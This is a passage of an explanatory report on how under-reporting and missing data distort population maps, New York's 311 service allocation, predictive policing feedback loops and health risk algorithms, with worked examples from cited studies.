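A headcount in one village shows only the combined effect of census omission and misplacement, so the dam test cannot separate the two errors, but it can show how large one must be for a given size of the other. WorldPop's count was 0.47 of the resettled population. Láng-Ritter and colleagues note that Paraguay's 2012 census may have missed a quarter of the population. If every census had done so, the first factor would be 0.75 and the second would have to be about 0.62, so 38 per cent of the people at these sites would still be missing because of misplacement. For omission to explain the whole shortfall, censuses would have to miss more than half the people in the surrounding census units, including any towns.

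Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspect the censuses because all five maps use census data and came out low. But the maps also share the problem with water, and several have trouble detecting rural buildings. Koebe and colleagues explain that population maps typically place people from small settlements in the nearest larger one. Official figures can also be too high. Paraguay's latest census found a population one-fifth smaller than previously thought, according to Social Science Space.

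Press coverage suggested that billions of people might be uncounted. Koebe and colleagues calculate that, read literally, the biases would imply 1 to 2.6 billion people missing from an official rural population of 3.24 billion in 2010. A literal reading is even less plausible than those figures suggest, because the biases are percentages of the true population, not the official one. Aalto University's *"Significant proportion" of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study* reports that the maps for 2010 missed between 32 and 77 per cent of rural people. If the official total had missed 77 per cent of rural people, the true rural population would be about 14 billion.

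On 24 November 2026, the original researchers added a note to that announcement, saying that the study does not estimate the world total and that people whom the maps put in the wrong place may still have been counted. They thus accepted the critics' main distinction but did not withdraw the finding about the sites.

The critics have overstated their case too. In its summary of the reply, WorldPop contrasts the claimed 50 per cent error with an estimate that reservoirs cause the maps to misplace only 1.2 to 1.9 per cent of rural people. The first figure is the error at the dam sites. The second is the share of rural people affected by reservoirs, which leaves out villages hidden by trees or missed for other reasons. WorldPop also reports that differences between the maps largely disappear when the area compared extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. Misplacement would produce this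 result, but maps that share census totals should agree over larger areas even if the census is wrong, so only a headcount of the wider area could show whether they are right.

### Villages, districts and countries

There is good evidence that the maps can be badly wrong for a single village. GHS-POP showed almost nobody at several dam sites with more than 1,000 people. Errors also occur far from reservoirs. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) compared GHS-POP with Mexican census tracts and found too many people in city centres and too few in outlying areas. *Addressing bias in national population density models* reports that, where rural areas lack electricity, night-time light biases national models towards cities. However, Láng-Ritter and colleagues found no link between a country's electrification and the bias at their sites. A ministry choosing where to put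 a clinic should therefore compare several maps and check doubtful villages on the ground.

The dam study's findings apply much less to districts. If a district consists of one or more whole census units, people misplaced within it still count towards its total, so the map's total is only as accurate as the census. Misplacement does matter when a programme covers an area that cuts across census units, such as a flood zone. *Counting Coastal Populations* (2026), from CIESIN, a research centre at Columbia University, describes a comparison of five maps for low-lying parts of the US coast. Their 2020 estimates differed by as much as 6.4 million people, or 19 per cent. The simpler methods tended to overestimate the number of people at risk, so misplacement can make need look higher as well as lower.

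The dam sites provide no usable estimate of how many people are missing nationally. Checks on the censuses themselves, such as the follow-up surveys in the United States and South Africa, provide better evidence.

### Maps made since 2010

Only six of the 307 sites had a map from 2010, and none had a later one. WorldPop's bias shrank from about −80 per cent in 2000 to −32 per cent in 2010, but six sites are too few to establish a trend. At the five of these sites outside China, its error ranged from −79 per cent in Myanmar to +51 per cent in Cambodia.

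Software has since become much better at finding buildings. A map from Meta detected 83 per cent of rural buildings in a test in Malawi, compared with about 4 per cent for the kind of building data behind GHS-POP. But detecting more buildings does not guarantee a higher rural count. Láng-Ritter and colleagues cite a large comparison in which Meta's map showed fewer rural people than WorldPop or LandScan.

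Local tests suggest that recent maps could be much more accurate. In *A study on the refined population spatialization method integrating multi-source data*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a model for Yuxi in China that was over 40 per cent more accurate than WorldPop and LandScan when compared with the 2020 census at village level. The local model had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to Yuxi's own village counts. The result also does not show whether the global maps put too few people in the countryside.

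When a map starts from a census total, better building data can help place people more accurately but cannot add people the census missed. "Bottom-up" maps can include them. Interviewers count everyone in a sample of small areas, typically about three hectares each. A model fitted to these counts then uses buildings and other features to estimate the population everywhere else, with a range of uncertainty. Burkina Faso, Mali, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan and Colombia have used such methods.

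But these maps need measurements of their own. In Papua New Guinea, trees and clouds hide settlements from satellites. *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys* (Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines incomplete settlement data with counts from health campaigns. Tatem and colleagues warn that such counts can omit households, include them twice or exaggerate their size. Where conflict keeps interviewers out, the model has to assume that buildings hold as many people as similar ones in safer areas. A wealth map of Middle Juba similarly has to rely on labels from the rest of Somalia.

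## City services in New York that depend on residents' reports

Many cities rely on residents to report problems that a population map cannot show, such as flooded streets and trees about to fall. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them, which is the same difficulty the aid office has with districts East and West. Researchers working with New York's data have tried three ways to distinguish these two possibilities using records the city already holds.

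### From a phone call to an inspection

New York set up 311, a phone line for non-emergency requests, in 2003. It now receives more than 3 million reports a year by phone, text and app. Officials treat the volume of complaints as a guide to need. In Amsterdam News' *Data reveals top reasons why New Yorkers call 311* (2025), the state comptroller's office says it hopes a new map of complaints will help officials "identify neighborhoods that need help".

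New York's parks department gets over 100,000 requests about trees a year, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Parks Department's response to tree-related service requests and inspection process* (2025). An inspector visits the reported tree, judges how likely it is to fail, and gives it a risk rating that sets the priority of the repair. In *Managing Tree Risk*, NYC Parks promises to deal with the most dangerous cases within seven days of the inspection. The department also routinely inspects trees that no one has reported.

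The department cannot inspect every tree that people report. Liu and Garg (2024) explain in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* that before a visit, the department knows only the category of the request, such as "hazard" or "prune", and not how dangerous the tree is. Inspections therefore follow requests closely. In 2019, each borough's share of inspections was within two percentage points of its share of requests.

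### What duplicate reports reveal

As with the aid office's records, an analyst cannot separate the number of problems from the reporting rate using yearly totals alone. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* that this remains true when the analyst knows the time and type of every report but discards duplicates. Duplicates supply the missing information. Several people often report the same fallen tree, and the city links their reports. Once the first report shows that the tree exists, the number of later ones depends on how readily people there report a tree, not on how many other trees have fallen.

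Suppose people report a damaged tree at random moments, at a constant average rate of λ reports per day. The estimate of λ for a neighbourhood is

λ = Σ Mᵢ / Σ (eᵢ − sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the time of the first report about tree i, eᵢ is usually the time of its inspection, and Mᵢ is the number of reports in between. The average wait from damage to first report is 1/λ. For example, three trees in one neighbourhood might produce these records:

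| Tree | Days from first report to inspection | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 3 |

The rate is 3/30 = 0.1 reports per day, so residents take 10 days on average to first report a fallen tree. A neighbourhood with nine later reports in the same 30 days would have a rate of 0.3 and an average delay of 3.3 days. Neither result depends on how many trees fell.

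The end of each period may depend on the reports already received, since inspectors often go first to trees with many reports, but not on reports still to come. For example, an analyst who ended each period just before the second report would count no reports after the first anywhere.

The chance that somebody reports a problem depends on both the reporting rate λ and how long the damage lasts. If it lasts T days, the chance is 1 − e^(−λT). When λ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per day, the chance rises from 86 per cent to almost 100 per cent for damage that lasts 20 days, and from 39 to 78 per cent for damage that lasts five days. A threefold difference in λ therefore does not mean that one neighbourhood reports three times as many of its problems. Slow reporting mostly delays the repair of lasting problems, but brief ones may never be reported.

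Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 tree requests from mid-2017 to mid-2020, which yielded 81,638 usable incidents. They let λ vary with the type of problem, the inspector's findings and the location. The table compares each borough's estimated reporting rate with its shares of requests and inspections in 2019, as given by Liu and Garg.

| Borough | Share of requests | Share of inspections | Reporting rate relative to borough average |
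|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 10.0% | 11.6% | 0.95 |
| Brooklyn | 29.9% | 29.5% | 0.68 |
| Manhattan | 7.3% | 7.2% | 1.55 |
| Queens | 40.0% | 39.6% | 0.78 |
| Staten Island | 12.8% | 12.1% | 1.28 |

Residents of Manhattan report comparable problems about twice as fast as residents of Queens. A typical dangerous tree goes unreported for an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a root damaging a pavement or sewer, the delays are 111 and 221 days. The gap is wider between smaller areas. Downtown Manhattan's census tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents each, have about three times the reporting rate of tracts in Queens.

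Residents of denser, richer, whiter and more educated tracts report faster, but these associations are small. A tract whose white share is one standard deviation higher has a reporting rate about 6 per cent higher, and poverty has no clear association with the rate. A correction based only on who lives in a tract would therefore miss much of the local variation in reporting.

### How far to trust the estimated delays

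The twofold gap in reporting rates between Manhattan and Queens is not obvious in the raw data. Manhattan had 1.12 reports per inspected incident, compared with 1.31 in Queens. The median time to inspection was 2.3 days in Manhattan and 5.5 in Queens, which left less time for duplicate reports in Manhattan. But dividing the number of reports after the first by these times gives almost the same rate in both boroughs. This comparison is rough, because the estimator uses total waiting time rather than medians. Still, the gap seems to depend considerably on adjusting for the type of problem and excluding repeat reports by the same person.

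Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, allowed a more direct check. The department received 15,266 tree requests in a day instead of the usual 200 or so. The researchers knew roughly when the damage had happened, so they could compare actual reporting delays with the model's estimates. The correlation between the two was 0.88 for the averages of 30 groups of incidents, sorted by estimated delay, but 0.20 for single incidents. Even a good model should have a low correlation for single incidents, because the time until someone reports a tree varies widely around its average.

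But the check covers only damage that people reported within ten days. Under the model, problems with average delays of 31 and 221 days would both average just under five days among the cases reported that soon. The storm data therefore support the estimates for dangerous trees but provide almost no evidence about delays of several months.

The estimated delays also depend on how the model treats incidents without duplicates. The model assumes that about two thirds of incidents could only have produced one report, for example because a resident wanted a tree pruned for personal reasons. By a rough calculation, dropping this assumption would make the estimated delays about three times as long. It would have much less effect on the comparison between boroughs, which the city needs to divide its inspectors.

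Hidden differences between streets are a more serious problem. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 damaged trees on main roads, each with a reporting rate of 0.2 per day, and 100 on side streets, each with a rate of 0.02. Neighbours clear away any tree that nobody reports within 20 days, and inspectors come five days after a first report. The city will hear of about 98 trees on main roads but only 33 on side streets. If it treats all 131 as one type, it will estimate a rate of 0.15 and conclude that it has missed about six trees, when it has missed 69. The unrecorded trees differ from those used to estimate how many are missing, as do people missed by both the census and its follow-up survey. Recording the type of street would solve the problem in this example.

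The method relies on first reports, so it has no data for a place where nobody reports anything. If each incident in a tract is reported only once, the tract's estimated reporting rate is zero. Liu and colleagues avoid such results by using data from neighbouring tracts to help estimate rates for tracts with few incidents, but this assumes that the neighbouring tracts behave similarly. The method also does not suit private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat, because they rarely have several independent witnesses.

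The city must also recognise duplicates reliably. The parks department linked them only for the 63 per cent of requests that it inspected, and the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report On The Department Of Parks And Recreation's Trees & Sidewalks* recommended training staff to identify them. Chicago's data are not limited to duplicates among inspected requests. Liu and colleagues also found large differences between neighbourhoods there, in over 900,000 reports about streets and water, though some of the associations with residents' characteristics differed from New York's.

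### What the parks department did with the results

The paper's three researchers, one of whom works for the parks department, used the department's data to trace delays from damage to repair. For the most dangerous trees, the delay was about two days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. If inspections and repairs in the slower boroughs took a day each, total delays there would be close to Brooklyn's. The city would also need to learn of the damage sooner to match Manhattan's delays.

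Liu and colleagues proposed three changes. The department could order requests by when the damage probably happened instead of when someone reported it. It could also assign more inspectors to areas where residents report slowly, or send inspectors there without waiting for a request. The department was "actively considering" all three changes, but the paper does not report that the department adopted any of them.

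Liu and Garg later worked with the department on how to divide inspections between boroughs. In simulations with 2019 data, their most balanced plan reduced the total harm from delays by 19 per cent and differences between boroughs by 55 per cent. Most of the gain persisted when they tested the plan on data from 2021 and 2022.

But this plan measures delay from the first report, so it counts a request that nobody inspects as a 100-day wait and leaves out damaged trees that nobody reports. It raises Manhattan's share of inspections from 7.2 to 9.1 per cent and lowers that of Queens from 39.6 to 38.6 per cent, although Queens residents take twice as long to report. Liu and Garg note that the city could add estimated reporting delays if it wanted to equalise the whole wait. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which designs a learned system for sorting New York's complaints, has the same weakness. Its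 fairness measure compares how many complaints the city acts on with how many it receives, and the paper recommends correcting for reporting rates first.

The department no longer uses residents' requests to decide where to plant new trees. It had a backlog of more than 42,000 requests and waits of up to seven years, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Arborcide City Quietly Axes Street Tree Requests* (2025). Residents could skip the queue by donating $1,800 to a foundation connected to the department. The department now divides the city into zones for planting. This removes the advantage of neighbourhoods that make more requests, but it would not work for fallen branches, whose location the city cannot know in advance.

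### Inferring floods from neighbouring tracts

Duplicate reports are of little use for street flooding, because 96.5 per cent of places have at most one report. Agostini, Pierson and Garg instead use the fact that floods spread across neighbouring areas. If a tract has no flood reports but all the tracts around it do, it has probably flooded too.

Their model gives each tract a hidden state A, which is 1 if the tract flooded and −1 if it did not. The probability that tract i flooded, given the states of the tracts j that border it, is

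P(Aᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2(θ₀ + θ₁ Σ Aⱼ)])

The parameter θ₀ sets how common flooding is, and θ₁ sets how strongly neighbouring tracts resemble each other. Only flooded tracts produce reports, and each does so with probability ψ, its reporting rate.

Suppose θ₀ is 0 and θ₁ is 0.15, which was the estimate for Hurricane Ida in 2021. A tract with five flooded neighbours and one dry one has a probability p of 77 per cent of having flooded. If nobody there reports a flood, the probability becomes

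p(1 − ψ) / [p(1 − ψ) + (1 − p)]

If no one reports a flood in a tract with a reporting rate of 0.8, the probability of a flood there falls to 40 per cent, because residents would probably have reported one. With a reporting rate of 0.2, it is still 73 per cent. An inspector choosing between two tracts with no reports and the same neighbours should therefore go to the one with the lower reporting rate. In practice the neighbours' states are unknown too, so the software starts with a guess for every tract and updates the guesses many times.

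Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to reports from about the first four hours of Ida, by which time residents had reported floods in 177 of 2,221 tracts. They then predicted which tracts would have reports over the following days. One version of the model used the same reporting rate everywhere, and another let the rate vary with residents' income, race, education, age and housing. They also tested both versions on simulated floods, where they knew which tracts had flooded. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

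| Model | Later reports after Ida | Simulated floods |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate varies with residents | 0.680 | 0.642 |
| Same reporting rate everywhere | 0.682 | 0.520 |
| Share of neighbours that reported | 0.647 | 0.513 |
| Gaussian process, a standard smoothing method | 0.629 | 0.501 |

Varying the reporting rate made no difference to the AUC for real reports but a large difference for simulated floods. The simulation favoured the more complex model because the researchers used that model to generate the floods. The test on real reports could not show much about which model was better, because it counts a tract with an unreported flood as a tract without a flood. Identifying such a tract therefore does not improve a model's AUC.

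The choice did change who would get help. The researchers imagined a city sending inspectors to the 100 silent tracts most likely to have flooded. With one reporting rate for everyone, non-white residents and people without a high-school degree would get a smaller share of the inspections than their share of the population in silent tracts. Varying the rate narrowed these gaps.

Agostini and colleagues used population shares as the standard of fairness because nobody knew which tracts had flooded. This would be the right standard only if flooding affected all groups equally. A fair plan would give poorer residents more than their population share if they were more likely to live on low ground, and less if they were more likely to live on higher ground.

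The model also assumes that residents' characteristics can affect whether they report a flood but have no direct effect on whether one happens. Using pooled data from three storms, the researchers estimated that the average reporting rate for white residents was 24 per cent higher than for Black residents and 18 per cent higher than for Hispanic residents. If mostly white areas had in fact flooded more often, the model could wrongly attribute some of the extra reports to a higher reporting rate. The tuberculosis study in Brazil had the same difficulty in telling whether poverty affected the disease or its detection.

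This method also fails when a tract and all its neighbours flood but nobody reports it, because the model will probably treat the whole area as dry. It is less suited to problems that do not spread, since a broken branch in one tract reveals little about trees in the next.

### Adding inspectors' ratings

A city can measure under-reporting more directly where inspectors have recorded conditions independently of complaints. New York, for example, rates each street from 1 to 10 about once a year. If two streets have the same rating but residents complain more about one, the difference must come from how readily residents report problems or from something the rating misses.

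Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million reports about 139 kinds of problem with just over a million inspections from 2021 to 2023. The inspections covered only five kinds: streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. Their model learns a row of numbers for each tract, partly from neighbouring tracts, and another for each kind of problem. It multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds up the results to predict the rating r. The probability of a report is then

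P(report) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(α r + θ·X)])

where X describes the tract's residents. The coefficient α captures how reports depend on actual conditions, and θ captures how they depend on who lives there. Places with both a rating and a record of reports allow the model to estimate the two separately.

The researchers trained the model on 18 months of data and tested it on the next six, repeating this for 13 overlapping periods. The table gives the average correlations between predictions and later records.

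| Data used | Correlation with later ratings | Correlation with later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and ratings | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Ratings only | 0.52 | not tested |
| Reports only | 0.10 | 0.54 |

Balachandar and colleagues emphasise that the combined model's predictions correlate 5.3 times as strongly with the ratings as those of a model that uses only reports. Almost all of that gain comes from the ratings, since a model that uses no reports does about as well. The model trained only on reports was by far the best at predicting later reports and the worst at predicting conditions. So when a system can be tested only against later reports, as with the flood model, a good result may not mean that it predicts conditions well.

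Reports might still help a city that can afford few inspections. With most of the ratings removed, adding reports kept predictions for rodents fairly accurate, while the model that used only ratings did little better than guessing. For the other four kinds of problem, reports predicted ratings poorly and added little.

The ratings are useful as a check only if complaints did not decide where inspectors went. According to Balachandar and colleagues, this was true of four of the five kinds. But rodent inspectors both respond to complaints and work through whole blocks on a schedule, and the data do not distinguish the two types of visit. The researchers therefore counted the inspections in each tract each week and kept only those from the half of tracts with the most. Scheduled visits cluster together, so this should remove many isolated visits that followed a complaint.

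The filter is imperfect because it keeps a complaint-driven visit if inspectors were also checking the surrounding blocks that week, or if many residents of the tract complained at once. Rodents are also the only problem for which reports predicted ratings well. Some of that accuracy could come from inspections that the reports triggered. The city could settle this by recording the reason for each visit.

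For the 134 kinds of problem without ratings, the model assumes that residents' characteristics affect reporting the same way they do, on average, for the five with ratings. The researchers could test this assumption only on simulated data in which different problems had similar reporting patterns. Real patterns vary more. Tracts with more renters report damaged trees faster, according to Liu and colleagues, but are less likely to report floods, according to Agostini and colleagues. A city should therefore be wary of using reporting rates for one problem to correct the records of another.

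The reasons some tracts report more than others are also uncertain. When each characteristic was considered separately, tracts with higher incomes and tracts with larger white populations reported more for the same rating. When the model included all the characteristics together, both associations became negative, while those for education, age, renting and density remained positive. Income itself may therefore not be the reason higher-income tracts report more.

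Ratings can also reveal problems that residents rarely report. In Boston's Jamaica Plain neighbourhood, residents made 13,896 requests for pothole repairs over 14 years but very few reports of cracked or weathered road surfaces, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Residents Algorithms See Different Problems*. Adjusting for differences between neighbourhoods would not uncover these defects if residents everywhere ignored them.

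### How inspections shape later data

If a city sends inspectors where past records show the most problems, they will find and record more problems there, and a model trained on the new records will send them back. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process for software that sends police to areas with many recorded crimes.

In the model, an urn of coloured balls represents the records, with red for area A and black for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour. When both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in A is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100 per cent.

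If the rates differ even slightly, one area eventually gets all the patrols. Let a patrol discover a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. With n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the chance that the next new ball is red is

0.10 n_A / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

With equal numbers of balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is 47.6 per cent, which is A's true share of crime. But once the share of red balls falls to 47.6 per cent, that chance drops to 45.2 per cent. B's higher crime rate is counted again each time, so A's share of patrols shrinks towards zero.

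Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's discoveries, A's share of patrols settles at 46.4 per cent, close to the correct 47.6. The error is larger with crime rates of 10 and 30 per cent, when A would get 18 per cent of patrols instead of 25. A system like 311 should therefore be less prone to runaway feedback than one that learns only from its own inspections. But uneven reporting, as in East and West, introduces a separate error even without feedback.

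Some feedback remains in New York's records because the parks department has risk ratings only for trees it has inspected, and it usually inspects trees that someone reported. A model trained on those ratings learns little about trees in places where people rarely report them. People may also stop reporting when the city does not respond, though none of the three New York methods measures this.

Ensign and colleagues stop the feedback loop by correcting for how often officers visit each area. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A and both areas have a crime rate of 10 per cent, 100 patrols will discover about nine crimes in A and one in B. The system then discards each crime found in A with 90 per cent probability and each one found in B with 10 per cent probability. On average this leaves 0.9 crimes from each area, so the recorded rates are equal. Weighting each crime in inverse proportion to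 the area's share of patrols works similarly. Crimes reported by residents don't need this correction, because they do not depend on where officers went.

A simulation based on drug crime in Oakland divided patrols between the two areas with the most recorded crime. The area with the most should have received 57 per cent of the patrols. It ended up with all of them when the urn model learned only from officers' discoveries, and with about 57 per cent after the correction. The same correction worked for PredPol, a commercial policing program, although its predictions remained noisy.

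The correction requires a record of every visit, including those that found nothing, and at least some visits to every area. It also assumes that a visit is equally likely to uncover an existing problem in any area. Ensign and colleagues caution that the correction may fail if discoveries and reports do not follow the true rates.

Inspecting some places at random would meet the first two conditions and also provide a check on reporting. Suppose a city inspects 1,000 randomly chosen trees in East and 1,000 in West, and finds 50 damaged trees in each. If residents had already reported 30 of those in East and 10 of those in West, the reporting rates are about 60 and 20 per cent. With only 50 damaged trees in each district, the margin of error is plus or minus 11 to 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that residents report a smaller share of the damage in West, but the city would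 need a larger sample to decide exactly how many inspectors to move.

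## Health care programmes that learn need from past records

A city can inspect a tree that nobody reported, but a health system usually learns of an illness only when the patient comes in. A patient who misses a visit may also miss a test, and without the test there may be no diagnosis, prescription or bill to record. People who have trouble getting care can therefore look healthier in medical records than they are.

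Insurance does not remove this problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large US academic hospital, all insured. In records from 2013 to 2015, the Black patients had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses on average but 13 per cent fewer outpatient visits, and their care cost only 12 per cent more. They made nearly twice as many emergency visits. Possible reasons for this pattern include transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own treatment of Black patients.

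### An algorithm that predicted cost

The hospital used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a care-management programme, which offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. Patients in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. Doctors considered enrolling others who scored above the 55th percentile.

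Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether patients with the same score had the same outcome on average, whatever their race:

E[outcome | score, Black] = E[outcome | score, White]

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients.

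To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. Black patients' share of automatic enrolment rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase shows the size of the bias, but a real model could not be expected to achieve it, because the swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be.

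A second experiment better shows what a new label could achieve. The researchers trained three models that differed only in their label and looked at the top 3 per cent of patients under each.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
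| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each score level.

The programme was partly meant to save money, so cost was a defensible choice. But care management saves money mainly by preventing crises, so avoidable cost would have suited that aim better. The count of chronic conditions also has a weakness, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits. If that left more of their illnesses undiagnosed, a model trained on the count would still underestimate their need.

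The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to build such changes into a later version.

### Cost as a label since 2019

Spending remains a common label. Medicare adjusts its payments to private insurers with a score called Hierarchical Condition Categories (HCC), which uses diagnoses to predict spending. *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score* (2025) reports that the score overpredicts rural patients' spending but underpredicts their risk of death. An auditor who looked only at spending would conclude that Medicare was already generous to rural patients.

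How thoroughly doctors record diagnoses also affects how much each diagnosis adds to an insurer's payment. Suppose doctors record diabetes in 100 patients, who each cost $5,000 more than people without it. More thorough recording then adds 50 milder cases that each cost $2,000 more. The average extra cost falls to $4,000, and so does the payment for a severe case. *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* (2026) finds this effect in Medicare data. The effect could hurt patients whose doctors record little, since they have fewer recorded diagnoses and each brings in less. But when the study based the payment weights on private insurers' own, more heavily coded records, it found no added disincentive to enrol rural or minority patients.

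Some programmes use other labels. One of the models that Hilltop (2026) maintains for primary care in Maryland predicts hospital stays that, under federal definitions, good outpatient care might have prevented. Poor access to care tends to raise the number of these stays, but it lowers total spending.

Developers can also compare labels before building a system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests a method for this on the cost case and reports that 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

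If cost has to remain the label, the choice of inputs matters more than usual. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines this problem with the same case. Suppose people who live far from a hospital are slightly sicker than others but spend less because they go less often. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost but worsen its ranking of need.

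### Patients who never had the test

Cost was a poor label for need, but insurers had a figure for every patient, even if it was zero. A cancer test result can be a good label, but it is missing for everyone who was never tested. Choosing another label does not solve that problem, so the analyst needs some outside information about the untested patients.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, use the known rate of a disease for this purpose. They studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large collection of volunteers' health data. Over ten years, 51 per cent had a mammogram, and 3 per cent of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. National statistics suggested a rate of about 2 per cent for all the women. If q is the rate among the untested,

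0.02 = 0.51 × 0.03 + 0.49 × q

so q is about 1 per cent. The untested women were on average at much lower risk than the tested ones, though not at zero risk.

To predict risk for each woman, the model links cancer and testing:

P(cancer) = 1 / (1 + exp[−r]), where r = β·X + Z

P(test) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r + δ·X)])

X holds seven recorded features, such as age, genetic risk and previous biopsies. Z is risk that the data omit but a doctor or patient may notice, for example from a lump. Because Z affects both cancer and testing, the test results are missing not at random. The coefficients δ capture reasons for testing other than risk, including the British policy of inviting women for screening from age 50. The researchers set δ to zero for height, age at first period and previous biopsies, assuming that these affect testing only through risk. A special case of the model is equivalent to Heckman's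 selection model, a standard correction in economics.

Without the known disease rate, the model predicted that breast cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. Younger women rarely have mammograms, so those who do are unusually likely to have cancer. Giving extra weight to tested women who resembled the untested did not remove the error, because the two groups still differed in unobserved factors (Z). Adding the disease rate produced a more plausible age trend.

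The check on untested women included only those who returned for a later visit. Of these women, 4.1 per cent of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had since developed cancer, compared with 1.6 per cent of the lowest fifth. The model's AUC was 0.63 for both tested and untested women. A simpler model that treated every untested woman as free of cancer reached 0.60 for both, so the practical gain was modest.

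The results changed little when Balachandar and colleagues assumed that the rate among untested women was 50 per cent higher or lower. But women who return for a visit may differ from those who don't, and their cancers were counted only if diagnosed. The method would be harder to apply to a disease that often goes undetected, such as diabetes, if the known rate came from diagnoses. A single national rate also doesn't show which groups the missing cases belong to. The model's estimates suggested that Black and Asian women had fewer mammograms than their risk warranted, but the data included too few of these women to rule out chance.

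### Family histories recorded less well

Sometimes the outcome is recorded for everyone, but an input is less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines family history of colorectal cancer, which doctors use to decide whom to screen. The data covered 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69 per cent of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White ones to report a family history (5.9 against 8.4 per cent) and more likely not to know (7.2 against 4.4 per cent), although they had slightly more colorectal cancer.

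The researchers compared a model that ignored race with one that included it, both as a general factor and in combination with family history. The race-blind model multiplied anyone's odds of cancer by 1.26 if they reported a family history. These are the odds in the other model, relative to a White person with no known family history:

| | No known family history | Family history |
|---|---|---|
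| White | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

A reported family history thus helped considerably to predict risk for White participants but hardly at all for Black participants. The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk, and including race corrected this. Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent, while the overall AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613.

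Poor recording probably explains less of this than the title suggests. Suppose 8.4 per cent of both groups truly had a family history, and it multiplied the risk by 1.74, as it did for White participants in a simpler model. If only 5.9 per cent of Black participants reported it, those wrongly recorded as having no family history would slightly raise the risk among everyone recorded that way, and the ratio would fall from 1.74 to about 1.71. Even if 20 per cent truly had a family history, the ratio would be 1.57. The actual ratio for Black participants was 0.98, with an upper confidence limit of 1.29. Something else must have contributed, such as people reporting a relative's cancer wrongly. Zink and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes, though their results held when they coded family history differently and added income, education and insurance.

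The general factor for race probably caused much of the change in who counted as high-risk, because 94 per cent of Black participants reported no family history. The race factor reflects differences in screening, access to care and environment as well as data quality.

Many doctors object to race adjustments because of their record. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) describes a formula that raised estimates of Black patients' kidney function by about 16 per cent, which delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) reports that medical societies have been removing race from their algorithms. The kidney formula made Black patients look healthier, while the cancer model made them look more at risk, so each adjustment should be tested separately. The label also matters, because an algorithm that predicts cost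 could learn from race data that Black patients cost less than equally ill White ones.

In the long term, it may be better to measure the factors that race stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) presents a method for finding these factors and applies it to lung function. For family history, a clinic could record whether anyone asked the patient about it and how sure the patient was of the answer.

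### Families with more records

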